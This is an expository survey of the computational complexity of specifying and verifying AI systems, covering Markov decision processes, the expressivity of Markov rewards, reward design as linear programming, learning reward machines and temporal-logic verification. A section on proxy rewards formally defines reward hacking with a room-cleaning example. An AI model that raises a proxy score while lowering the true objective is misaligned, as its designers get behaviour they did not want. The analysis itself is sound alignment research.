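# The computational complexity of verifying and synthesizing specifications for AI systems

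## Four problems about specifications and how their difficulty is measured

A specification is a formal or written statement of what a system should do, used to judge its behaviour. For an AI system, it may be a reward function that scores each step, a logical formula about how events must unfold, a limit on some unwanted quantity, or a principle in ordinary language. Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a problem requires. Its results about specifications, like those about route planning or code-breaking, are proofs that a problem has a fast method or that it has none. Some of these proofs rest on unproved assumptions.

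"Specifying" or "checking" an AI system may mean any of four problems, which differ in difficulty. Suppose a warehouse manager wants a delivery robot. The manager has to construct a specification, which means stating what they want precisely enough to judge a robot by it. An engineer may then have to translate the specification, for example by turning the rule "never enter the loading bay while a truck is moving" into numerical rewards, because the learning software accepts only rewards. Someone has to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that meets the specification, which is called synthesis. An inspector who receives the finished robot has to verify that its policy meets the specification.

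Of the four problems, constructing a specification and translating one are the easiest to confuse. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the question of what task a designer, Alice, has in mind from the question of which signal will convey it to a learning agent, Bob. The paper treats reward as an answer to the second question, a language for expressing tasks, so a task can exist even if no reward expresses it. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact test for a good translation: every policy that is optimal for the new specification must also be optimal for the old one. Policies that were optimal for the old specification need not be optimal for the new one. The test has to hold for all transition probabilities the environment might have, because a learning system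 does not know them in advance.

### Environments, policies and value

The usual model of the robot's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, and a table that gives, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

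In general, a policy maps the whole history so far to a probability for each action. A positional policy depends only on the current state. A deterministic policy gives probability 1 to a single action at each step, while a stochastic policy may randomise. An environment with ten states and four actions available in each has 4^10 = 1,048,576 deterministic positional policies and infinitely many stochastic ones.

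Comparing policies by reward requires a rule for combining rewards over an endless run. Discounted value multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, and takes the expected sum. Limit-average value is the long-run average reward per step. Suppose the robot starts at a dock and keeps trying a door that sticks one time in four until it gets through, then stays at the shelves for good. Each try has a reward of −1, each step at the shelves has a reward of 2, and γ is 0.8. The expected discounted number of tries is 1 + (0.8 × 0.25) + (0.8 × 0.25)² + … = 1.25. The discount factors for all steps, 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, sum to 5, which leaves 3.75 for the shelves. The policy's discounted value is therefore (−1 × 1.25) + (2 × 3.75) = 6.25.

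Its limit-average value is 2, because the robot spends all but a finite number of steps at the shelves. If the door sticks 99 times in 100, the limit average is still 2, but the discounted value drops to about −4.42. A complete specification therefore has to include the choice between limit-average and discounted value as well as the reward.

The figures 1.25 and 3.75 make up the policy's occupancy measure: the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit each pair of state and action. In symbols, with s for states, a for actions and Pr for probability under the policy,

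ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a),

and for a reward r(s, a) the value is

V = Σ r(s, a) · ρ(s, a),

summed over all pairs. This is the dot product of two lists of numbers, one for what the designer rewards and one for what the policy does. A change of reward leaves the occupancy list as it was.

Occupancy measures also make it possible to find the best policy without trying a million policies one by one. The discounted visits to a state must equal 1 if the run starts there, plus γ times the visits that flow in from elsewhere or from the state itself. At the dock, this gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1.25 = 1.25. These equations and the value are both linear in ρ(s, a), so the best policy in the ten-state environment can be found by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. This one has 40 unknowns and ten equations. Dividing each ρ(s, a) in the solution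 by the total for its state gives the policy. Linear programs have long had polynomial-time algorithms. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports that OpenAI has also settled the old question of whether there is a strongly polynomial algorithm, one whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how long the numbers are.

### Statements about whole runs

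Some requirements are awkward to express as a score per step. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite runs directly. Its formulas combine propositions that are true or false in each state, such as "at the charger", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time.

- Next (○): the condition holds one step from now. "At the next step the robot is at rest."
- Eventually (◇): it holds now or at some later step. "The robot eventually reaches the charger."
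- Always (□): it holds now and at every later step. "The robot is always off the stairs."
- Until (U): one condition holds at every step before another comes true, and the other does come true. "The gate stays shut until the train has passed."

Next and until are enough to define the other operators. "Eventually p" is "true until p", and "always p" is "not eventually not p". Operators also nest. For example, "always eventually at the charger" means that the robot returns to the charger infinitely many times.

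For an LTL specification, the value of a policy is the probability that a run satisfies the formula. A policy that keeps the robot off the stairs forever in 97 per cent of runs has value 0.97. A finite recording can show that a run has violated "always off the stairs" or satisfied "eventually at the charger". But no finite recording can show whether a run satisfies "always eventually at the charger", so checking that formula requires reasoning from a model of the system.

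### Reductions and complexity classes

Complexity theory measures the resources a computation needs as a function of the length n of its input. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Exponential time allows growth like 2ⁿ, and doubly exponential time allows growth like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. At n = 5, these three functions equal 25, 32 and about 4.3 billion.

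The main tool for comparing problems is the reduction, a fast procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, called a clique. Another standard problem, 3-SAT, is to set variables so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause has the form "x or not-y or z". The reduction from 3-SAT to clique draws a dot for every entry in every clause, then joins two dots if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as x and not-x would. A list of m clauses has a solution exactly when the drawing contains a clique of m dots. A fast method for finding cliques would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT.

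A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. To prove a new problem hard, one reduces a known hard problem to it, since a reduction in the other direction proves only that the new problem is no harder than the known one.

A problem's complexity also depends on what counts as input. If the group size is fixed at 300, trying every group of that size among n users takes about n^300 steps, which is polynomial in n but infeasible in practice. The problem is NP-complete when the group size is part of the input.

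The table gives one problem for each class. Four of the problems involve a control panel with n switches and a set of buttons, where a button's effect may depend on how the switches are set.

| Class | What defines it | A problem to picture |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves it in polynomial time | Does this street map contain a route from the station to the museum? |
| NP | A yes-answer has a proof that is quick to check | Does this network contain k people who are all friends? |
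| coNP | A no-answer has a proof that is quick to check | Is this network free of any k people who are all friends? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory is enough | Can some sequence of button presses bring the panel to a target setting? |
| EXPTIME | Exponential time is enough | The buttons are unreliable, but the operator sees every switch. Does some strategy reach the target whatever happens? |
| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory is enough | The same unreliable panel, with the operator blindfolded |
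| 2EXPTIME | Doubly exponential time is enough | The same unreliable panel, with the operator seeing only some switches |
| Undecidable | No algorithm always halts with the right answer | Will this computer program ever stop? |

Each problem except the street map and the halting program is complete for its class. The reliable panel appears to lie outside NP because its shortest solution can be too long to serve as a quickly checkable proof. With 20 switches, it may take about a million presses. The problem is in NP if the question is only whether a solution exists within a number of presses polynomial in n.

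Undecidability comes from unlimited memory. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow recalls that no general method can tell whether a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unbounded memory, will halt, even when it starts on a blank tape. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what such a machine computes, so no verifier can work for arbitrary programs. It is easy, however, to verify a positional policy in a finite MDP with explicitly listed states, because its discounted value can be found by solving a system of linear equations, one per state.

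### What NP-hardness implies while P versus NP is open

Apart from coNP, each class in the table from P to 2EXPTIME contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, so an EXPTIME-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP, and PSPACE-hardness does so only if P differs from PSPACE.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been resolved. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Others are more hopeful. The theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in late November that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far" (quoted in Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). Such a proof would make every NP-hardness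 result unconditional.

Aaronson was writing in the week when Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question that concerns only formulas built by addition and multiplication. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not carry over because the proof supplies no technique for handling ordinary computation, which may be much more powerful than algebraic circuits.

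An October result directly affects hardness claims. Many papers rely on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, the exponential-time hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Lower bounds that rest on the hypothesis have lost their support, including the bound that finding a clique of size k in a graph with n vertices takes essentially n^k steps. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that these bounds may still be true. NP-hardness results are unaffected. The algorithm yields nothing new even for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

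### Long lists and short descriptions

"Polynomial" always means polynomial in the length of the input, and the same environment can be described by a long input or a short one. Twenty yes-or-no variables (is the door open, is the battery low) describe 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. An explicit description lists every state and its transitions. A succinct description gives the twenty variables and a few rules for how each action changes them, and may fit on a page. With 300 variables, there are more states than atoms in the observable universe, but the rules may still fit on a few pages.

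An algorithm that runs in time proportional to the number of states is fast when the input is the list, but takes exponential time when the input is the page of rules. If the input lists every setting of the switches, the complexity drops to P for both the reliable panel and the unreliable panel in full view, to PSPACE for the blindfolded version, and to EXPTIME for the partly visible one. The puzzles are the same, but complexity is measured relative to the length of the input, which is now exponentially longer.

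Specifications can be long or short in the same way. One task type that Abel and colleagues study is a set of acceptable policies. They give polynomial-time algorithms that build a matching reward when one exists, but in the ten-state environment the set can contain up to 1,048,576 policies. Any subset of these could be the acceptable one, so specifying an arbitrary subset takes about a million bits. Short specifications exist only for sets with some pattern, such as "all policies that stay off the stairs". Alur and colleagues say their work differs from that of Abel and colleagues in this respect, because an LTL formula is succinct while an ordering over policies is explicit. Policies can also have short descriptions, since a neural network compactly describes choices in a vast number of states.

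### Samples, and the cost of typical cases

The amount of experience a learner needs is a separate measure of difficulty from computing time. In the setting of Alur and colleagues, the learner does not know the transition probabilities, but it has a simulator that can return to the starting state or take an action and report the next state. Convergence in the limit is a weak guarantee that the values of the learner's policies eventually approach the best possible value, with no bound on how long this takes. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee sets a bound N in advance. Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability p, there must be a probability of at least 1 − p that the algorithm outputs a policy more than ε below the optimal value at most N times. N may depend on the numbers of states and actions, the size of the specification, 1/p and 1/ε, but not on the unknown probabilities.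 The guarantee is efficient if N is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/p and 1/ε. Algorithms with efficient guarantees exist for discounted reward.

This bound does not limit the computation done between samples. An operator who has the full rules of the control panel needs no samples and still faces a PSPACE-complete problem. Other problems require many samples but little computation. If a door jams once in a million tries, an inspector needs about three million tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it jam at least once, and the only computation is counting.

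Hardness theorems also concern the worst case. An NP-hardness proof shows that, if P differs from NP, every polynomial-time method fails on some inputs, but it doesn't show how common those inputs are. Programs for satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT, solve many large practical instances, and Fortnow now teaches NP-completeness as "a starting point to try other approaches". The leading method for satisfiability, conflict-driven clause learning, guesses values for variables and, when it reaches a contradiction, adds a clause that rules out the cause.

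A better worst-case bound may not help in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider uses the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the company's new algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning on practical problems.

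## Building a reward function for a given task

The reward-design problem is to take an environment and a task, and either produce a reward that expresses the task or report that no such reward exists. Abel and colleagues study the problem for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current transition. They assume that the designer knows the environment's transition probabilities and discount factor, and they ignore how quickly an agent would learn from the reward. Even so, many tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. Linear programming can be used to determine whether a given task has one.

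### Three kinds of task

The simplest kind of task is a set of acceptable policies, chosen from the deterministic positional ones. A reward function can realise such a set in two ways. In the equal version, all acceptable policies have the same value from the starting state, and every other policy has a lower value. In the range version, the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

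An ordering of policies can specify more than which policy is best. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal as fast as possible" picks out the best policy, but it does not distinguish a robot that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. An ordering can rank the idle robot above the one that walks into the fire. It can also be partial, leaving some pairs of policies uncompared. A reward realises the ordering if the policies' values obey every comparison in it.

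The third kind of task is an ordering of trajectories, which are runs of some fixed length. A reward function realises the ordering if the discounted sums of rewards along the runs satisfy its comparisons. For example, the ordering can rank runs that reach the goal safely within thirty steps highest, followed by runs that reach a halfway point within twenty steps.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

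Suppose a robot alternates between a loading bay and some shelves regardless of what it does at each stop, and a coin flip decides where it starts. At each stop it can charge its battery or scan the stock. The manager wants it to charge at one stop and scan at the other, but does not mind which stop it uses for which task.

With a discount factor of 0.8, the discount factors again sum to 5, so the expected discounted number of visits is 2.5 for each stop. Let CS stand for the policy "charge at the bay, scan at the shelves", and name the other three policies SC, CC and SS in the same way. Then

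V(CS) = 2.5 × [r(bay, charge) + r(shelves, scan)],

and the other values have the same form. The sum V(CS) + V(SC) contains each of the four rewards once, and so does V(CC) + V(SS). Whatever the rewards are,

V(CS) + V(SC) = V(CC) + V(SS).

If CS and SC both beat CC and SS, the left side would be larger than the right, so no Markov reward can realise either version of the manager's task. For example, a reward function could give 3 for charging and 1 for scanning at the bay, and 2 for charging and 0 for scanning at the shelves. The two acceptable policies then tie at 7.5, but CC has a value of 12.5.

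Abel and colleagues call this the XOR example, after the logical operation "exactly one of the two". They show that no reward function can capture the task, whatever the transition probabilities or discount factor. A more familiar task, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable, fails for the same reason.

The example also shows that the two versions of realisation differ. Suppose the manager accepts every policy except SS. A reward of 1 for charging gives CC a value of 5, CS and SC 2.5, and SS 0, which satisfies the range version. No reward can satisfy the equal version, because the equation makes all four values equal whenever three of them are.

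A reward function also cannot express a task in which one policy is acceptable and another is not if the two differ only in a state that the robot never reaches. Such policies have the same occupancy measure and hence the same value under every reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe exactly which sets of policies a reward can make optimal from every state. Each state must have a fixed, non-empty set of allowed actions, and the policy set must contain exactly the policies that always choose allowed actions. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. Conversely, every set of optimal policies has this form, because whether an action is optimal in one state never depends on which of the optimal actions a policy takes elsewhere. The manager's task requires allowing both actions in both states,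 which also makes CC and SS optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward has "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" as its only optimal policy.

Few sets pass this test. With ten states and four actions, each state has 15 possible menus, so there are 15^10, or about 577 billion, optimal sets out of 2^1,048,576 sets of deterministic policies. Each optimal set can be described in 40 bits, one for each state-action pair.

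### The linear program

If every policy visits every state, the equal version can be decided by counting the different actions that acceptable policies use in each state, multiplying these counts, and checking whether the product equals the number of acceptable policies. For the manager's task the product is 2 × 2 = 4, but there are only two acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues give a more general method that also covers the range version and environments where some policies never reach some states. For the equal version, the method has four steps.

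1. Find the fringe, which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure ρ of each acceptable policy and each fringe policy, by solving a system of linear equations.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns, with one number for each state-action pair. Require that all acceptable policies have equal values, and that the value of each fringe policy plus a margin ε is at most this common value. Since a value is the dot product of ρ and the rewards, all these requirements are linear.
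4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that none exist.

The rewards also need limits, say between −1 and 1. Without them, doubling all the rewards would double the margin, so the program would have no maximum whenever the task is expressible. The published pseudocode omits these limits. The range version drops the equalities and requires each acceptable policy to beat each fringe policy.

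In the XOR example, the fringe consists of CC and SS. The program requires V(CC) + ε ≤ V(CS) and V(SS) + ε ≤ V(CS), with V(CS) = V(SC). Adding the two inequalities gives V(CC) + V(SS) + 2ε ≤ V(CS) + V(SC). The two sums of values are equal, so ε cannot be positive. If the manager instead wants the robot to charge at the bay and does not care what it does at the shelves, the acceptable policies are CC and CS, and the fringe is SC and SS. The program then sets the reward at the bay to 1 for charging and −1 for scanning, makes the two rewards at the shelves equal, and finds a margin of 2.5 × 2 = 5.

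The only bad policies that the program compares with acceptable ones are those on the fringe, because these comparisons imply the rest. Any policy can be turned into any optimal policy through a chain of one-state changes that never lower the value. If an optimal policy lay outside the acceptable set, a chain to it from an acceptable policy would have to leave the set. The first policy outside would be a fringe policy at least as good as an acceptable one, which would violate the constraints. So all optimal policies are acceptable. A chain from any bad policy to an optimal one must therefore enter the acceptable set, and the policy just before it first enters is a fringe policy. Every acceptable policy is strictly better than this fringe policy, which is at least as good as the bad policy. The program also excludes no valid reward, because every constraint in it is part of the task.

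This saves a great deal of work. A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states and four actions that makes 30, so a set of 100 acceptable policies has a fringe of at most 3,000, out of more than a million policies. (The paper's bound of |A| fringe policies per acceptable policy is too low, but the correct bound is polynomial as well.)

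For orderings of policies, the program has one constraint per comparison and needs no fringe. Orderings of trajectories are simpler still, because the discounted sum along a given trajectory is already linear in the rewards.

The linear program takes time polynomial in the combined size of the environment and the explicit list of policies or comparisons. That list can be long even when the task is short to state. With two actions and n states, the rule "never press the red button in state 1" allows 2^(n−1) policies, and the program has to process all of them. A designer can avoid this here by directly penalising pressing the button in state 1. When a succinct task has no such obvious reward, the linear program does not provide a fast way to find one.

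### Rewards of only 0 and 1

The linear program relies on rewards that can take fractional values. Abel and colleagues also consider rewards restricted to 0 and 1. The input is an environment with rational transition probabilities and a list of strict comparisons between policies. The problem is to decide whether some such reward, depending only on the next state, satisfies all the comparisons. The problem is in NP because a proposed reward can be checked in polynomial time. They prove it NP-hard by a reduction from monotone 3-SAT, a version of 3-SAT in which each clause contains either three plain variables or three negated ones.

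The reduction builds an environment with a single decision, so a policy is a choice of action. Each action leads at random to one of several end states, and a policy's value is the average reward of the end states its action can lead to.

- Action a₀ leads to one end state and a₁ to another. The comparison a₀ < a₁ forces their rewards to be 0 and 1.
- Each variable x has an end state for "x" and another for "not x", and an action that leads to each with probability 1/2. This action must be better than a₀ and worse than a₁, so exactly one of the two end states has reward 1. That choice makes x true or false.
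- For the clause "x or y or z", an action leads to the end states for x, y and z with probability 1/3 each. It must be better than a₀, so at least one of the three has reward 1.
- For "not x or not y or not z", another action leads to the same three end states. It must be worse than a₁, so at least one of them has reward 0.

A reward satisfies every comparison exactly when it encodes a solution of the clauses. (In the last step, the printed proof uses the end states for the negated variables, which would reverse the clause. The plain ones make it work.)

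The same instances become trivial if rewards can be fractional, because a reward of 1/2 at every variable's end states satisfies all the comparisons about variables and clauses. The difficulty comes entirely from restricting rewards to whole numbers, and it matters to designers who want a simple signal for success or failure.

### One reward for several environments

A designer may not know which environment the robot will work in. If there are finitely many candidates with the same states and actions, the constraints for all of them can go into a single linear program, which can still be solved in polynomial time. But Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a reward function that works in each environment but none that works in all of them.

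In their example, the robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, and the task is to take action A in room 1 and action B in room 2. In the first environment, A means "stay" and B means "switch rooms", so the robot should end up in room 1. In the second, the meanings are reversed, so the robot should end up in room 2. A reward that depends only on the room has to favour one room, so it fails in the environment where the robot should end up in the other.

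This counterexample does not apply if the reward can also depend on the action, since 1 point for A in room 1 or B in room 2 works in both environments. Even such a reward cannot express some orderings across environments. Suppose the manager considers CS and SC equally good, and CC better than SS. If the robot visits both stops equally often, the bonus for charging over scanning must be the same at each. If it visits the bay three times as often as the shelves, the bonus at the shelves must be three times the bonus at the bay. No fixed set of rewards for state-action pairs meets both conditions.

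Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, a designer can penalise the states from which the agent cannot return. Those states differ between environments, however, and Skalse and Abate prove that if a modal task depends on the transitions, no ordinary reward orders the policies correctly in every environment. This is a serious limitation for reinforcement learning, where the agent is supposed to cope with environments whose transitions are unknown.

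### How common inexpressible tasks are

To estimate how often no reward function exists for a task, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point, and ran the linear program on each set. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the set and how much its policies differed.

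In nearly every configuration, no reward function could express some of the tasks. The range version was expressible clearly more often than the equal version. Expressibility fell as the sets grew, and it fell most strikingly as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. This is to be expected from the menus, since two policies that differ in several states can both be optimal only if every mixture of their choices is optimal too. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they sampled, which were all tiny. A random set is also a poor model of what people want, because a real task usually has some pattern.

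They also tested a designed reward on a four-by-three grid where the robot slips sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. Under both acceptable policies, the robot was extremely cautious next to the fire, making only moves that could not end in it and relying on slips to make progress. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, quickly found one of these policies when trained on the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

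### Several rewards in place of one

The manager's task can be expressed if the robot has to meet requirements on two rewards at once. Charging earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, and scanning earns 0 under both. The value must be at least 1 on the first reward and at least −4 on the second, so the expected discounted number of charges must lie between 1 and 4. CS and SC each have 2.5 and pass, while SS has 0 and CC has 5, so both fail.

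In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) determines when several rewards can separate a given list of good policies from a list of bad ones, where a policy passes if it meets a lower bound on each reward. Suitable rewards and bounds exist exactly when no bad policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the good policies' measures. Each bad policy can then be excluded by its own reward and bound, so the number of rewards never needs to exceed the number of bad policies. Deterministic policies always meet the condition unless a good policy and a bad one have identical occupancy measures, because their measures are corners of the set of all possible measures, and a corner is never an average of other points. A single reward with a single bound is enough only if no weighted average of the good policies' measures equals a weighted average of the bad policies'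 measures. The XOR example fails this test because the midpoint between CS and SC is also the midpoint between CC and SS.

Miura gives no algorithm. If the policies are listed explicitly, one linear program per bad policy can check the condition, but finding the smallest number of rewards is a separate problem, and the bound allows up to one reward per bad policy. The result also doesn't cover policies on neither list. For example, a robot that flips a coin at each stop to decide whether to charge also averages 2.5 discounted charges, so it passes both tests, although half the time it does the same thing at two stops in a row.

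Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce an ordering of policies built from several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards also reproduces it. The ordering covers all policies, including stochastic ones. They set this demanding standard because training in a complex environment seldom finds an optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. Apart from degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express ranking policies by their worst score, giving one reward absolute priority over another, or maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold.

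Risk aversion is similarly hard to express. Many people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a concave function, such as the logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, including runs the environment makes impossible, their totals must be related by a straight line. No second Markov reward can therefore apply such a concave function to the first one's totals. This limit can disappear when only possible runs count. In a tree-shaped environment, where the robot never returns to an earlier state, a designer who knows the whole tree can reshape the totals freely.

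### Changing an existing reward at low cost

Sometimes a reward already exists and the designer only wants to rule out certain actions. If money or trust is at stake, the change to the reward should be small. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*. The input is an environment, its original reward, the admissible actions for each state and a tolerance ε > 0. The task is to find the new reward closest to the original in Euclidean distance such that every deterministic policy within ε of optimal takes only admissible actions in the states it visits.

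If any admissible policy exists, so does an acceptable reward, since a large enough bonus can make one such policy optimal. But finding the acceptable reward that requires the smallest change is NP-hard, and so is approximating it closely. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where the smallest change is at most ξ from those where it is more than ξ · √((|S||A|)^(1−p)). With 10,000 state-action pairs and p near 0, that factor is close to 100. The proof reduces from exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of choosing three-element sets that together contain every element exactly once. It works for any fixed ε and any fixed discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

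The problem is hard because the designer can choose which admissible policy to promote. There may be exponentially many, and some require much smaller changes to the reward function than others. If the designer has fixed the target policy, Banihashem and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that finds approximately the smallest change. The original problem is also easy if actions do not affect where the agent goes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately.

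For the general case, they propose a local search that starts from the best-performing admissible policy and looks for alternatives with a lower score, defined as the size of the reward change minus performance under the original reward. In one of their test grids, the agent gets points for walking on grass that the designer wants to protect. The search sent the agent to a different, lower-reward goal instead of around the grass, and scored 7.92, against 9.46 for promoting the best-performing admissible policy. In a grid with a cliff, the two methods tied at 1.59.

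Recent work on reward design often pursues other goals. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) starts from a given reward and looks for a replacement that should keep the agent on the original task (invariance), help it learn (informativeness) and consist mostly of zeros (sparseness). *MLREF* (2026), a method that uses language models to write reward functions, treats reward design as a search for the reward whose trained policy scores best on a separate fitness function. This needs no list of acceptable policies, but evaluating each candidate takes a training run, and an unsuccessful search does not prove that no good reward exists. The fitness function is also the real specification, and the reward is a proxy for it.

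### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy's value while lowering the true value. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true value. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if each policy either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can randomise, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1.

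They prove that, over all stochastic positional policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is again because value is linear in the occupancy measure. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not help. But over a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided that the policies do not all have the same occupancy measure.

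Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strict. Even one small disagreement that training is unlikely to encounter makes a proxy hackable, so a hackable proxy may still work well in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

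### Learning a reward with memory from examples

A little memory also solves the manager's problem. Giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot's action differs from its previous one makes CS and SC better than CC and SS. A finite-state machine that remembers the last action can give this reward. Such a machine is called a reward machine. If nobody can write one down, an algorithm may be able to infer it from recorded runs and their rewards.

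Finding the smallest machine that fits the records is hard, although finding some machine that fits is easy, because it can store every run. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that deciding whether some machine with at most k states fits a given sample is NP-complete. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String*, prove that the problem remains NP-complete for a single run with only two input symbols and two output symbols. Their paper is about finite-state machines in general, but the result covers Mealy machines, which, like reward machines, produce an output at each transition.

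Their proof builds on an earlier reduction from graph colouring, the problem of colouring a graph's vertices with K colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Each recorded run consists of a symbol for a vertex followed by a symbol for one of its edges. The recorded outputs differ for the two ends of an edge, so the machine must be in different states after reading two neighbouring vertices. These states act as colours, and a machine with K + 1 states fits the records exactly when K colours are enough. Dumitru and colleagues encode the symbols in binary and join all the runs into one, separated by long strings of zeros that force any small machine back to the same state.

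When there are several runs, finding even a nearly smallest machine is hard. If the smallest machine has m states, then unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a machine with at most m^c states, for any constant c. Polynomial-time methods exist for samples that cover the machine's behaviour thoroughly enough, but an observer who cannot reset the system or choose its inputs cannot ensure that the sample does so.

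In practice, researchers use satisfiability solvers for this problem. The 2019 paper encodes the question of whether a machine with k states fits as a formula, and raises k until the solver finds a solution. It reports that this approach does not scale to large problems. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also use satisfiability encodings, and the latter must also work out which events occur in which states. *FORM* (2025) reports that learning from traces with a logic-programming system quickly becomes infeasible as the number of machine states or observable events grows. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a nearly smallest machine from a single run is still an open problem.

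## Temporal-logic specifications in a known environment

If a designer can state a requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), an algorithm can build a machine from the formula, so the designer does not have to infer one from examples. If the designer also knows the environment's transition probabilities, they can use this machine to compute the best policy and its exact chance of success. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe this four-step method in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*.

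1. Turn the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a run one step at a time.
2. Combine the automaton with the model of the environment into a larger MDP, the product.
3. Find the parts of the product where the agent can stay forever while satisfying the formula.
4. Compute the highest probability with which any policy can reach one of those parts.

### The product of an automaton and an environment

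Suppose a robot should eventually reach the charger and never step on the stairs. The formula for this has the form "eventually a and never b", and its automaton has three states. The automaton starts in "waiting" and moves to "charged" when the robot reaches the charger. If the robot ever steps on the stairs, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton enters "charged" and never leaves it.

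The environment has four states, and the robot starts at the dock.

| Place | Action | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Short way | Charger (0.8) or stairs (0.2) |
| Dock | Long way | Hall |
| Hall | Cross | Charger (0.6), dock (0.3) or stairs (0.1) |
| Charger | Stay | Charger |
| Charger | Leave | Hall |
| Stairs | Climb back | Dock |

The product pairs each place with each automaton state, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 states. Only nine can occur, because the automaton updates as soon as the robot arrives somewhere. For example, the robot cannot be at the charger while the automaton is still waiting. The stairs lead back to the dock, so the robot's location alone does not show whether it has broken the rule, but the product state does.

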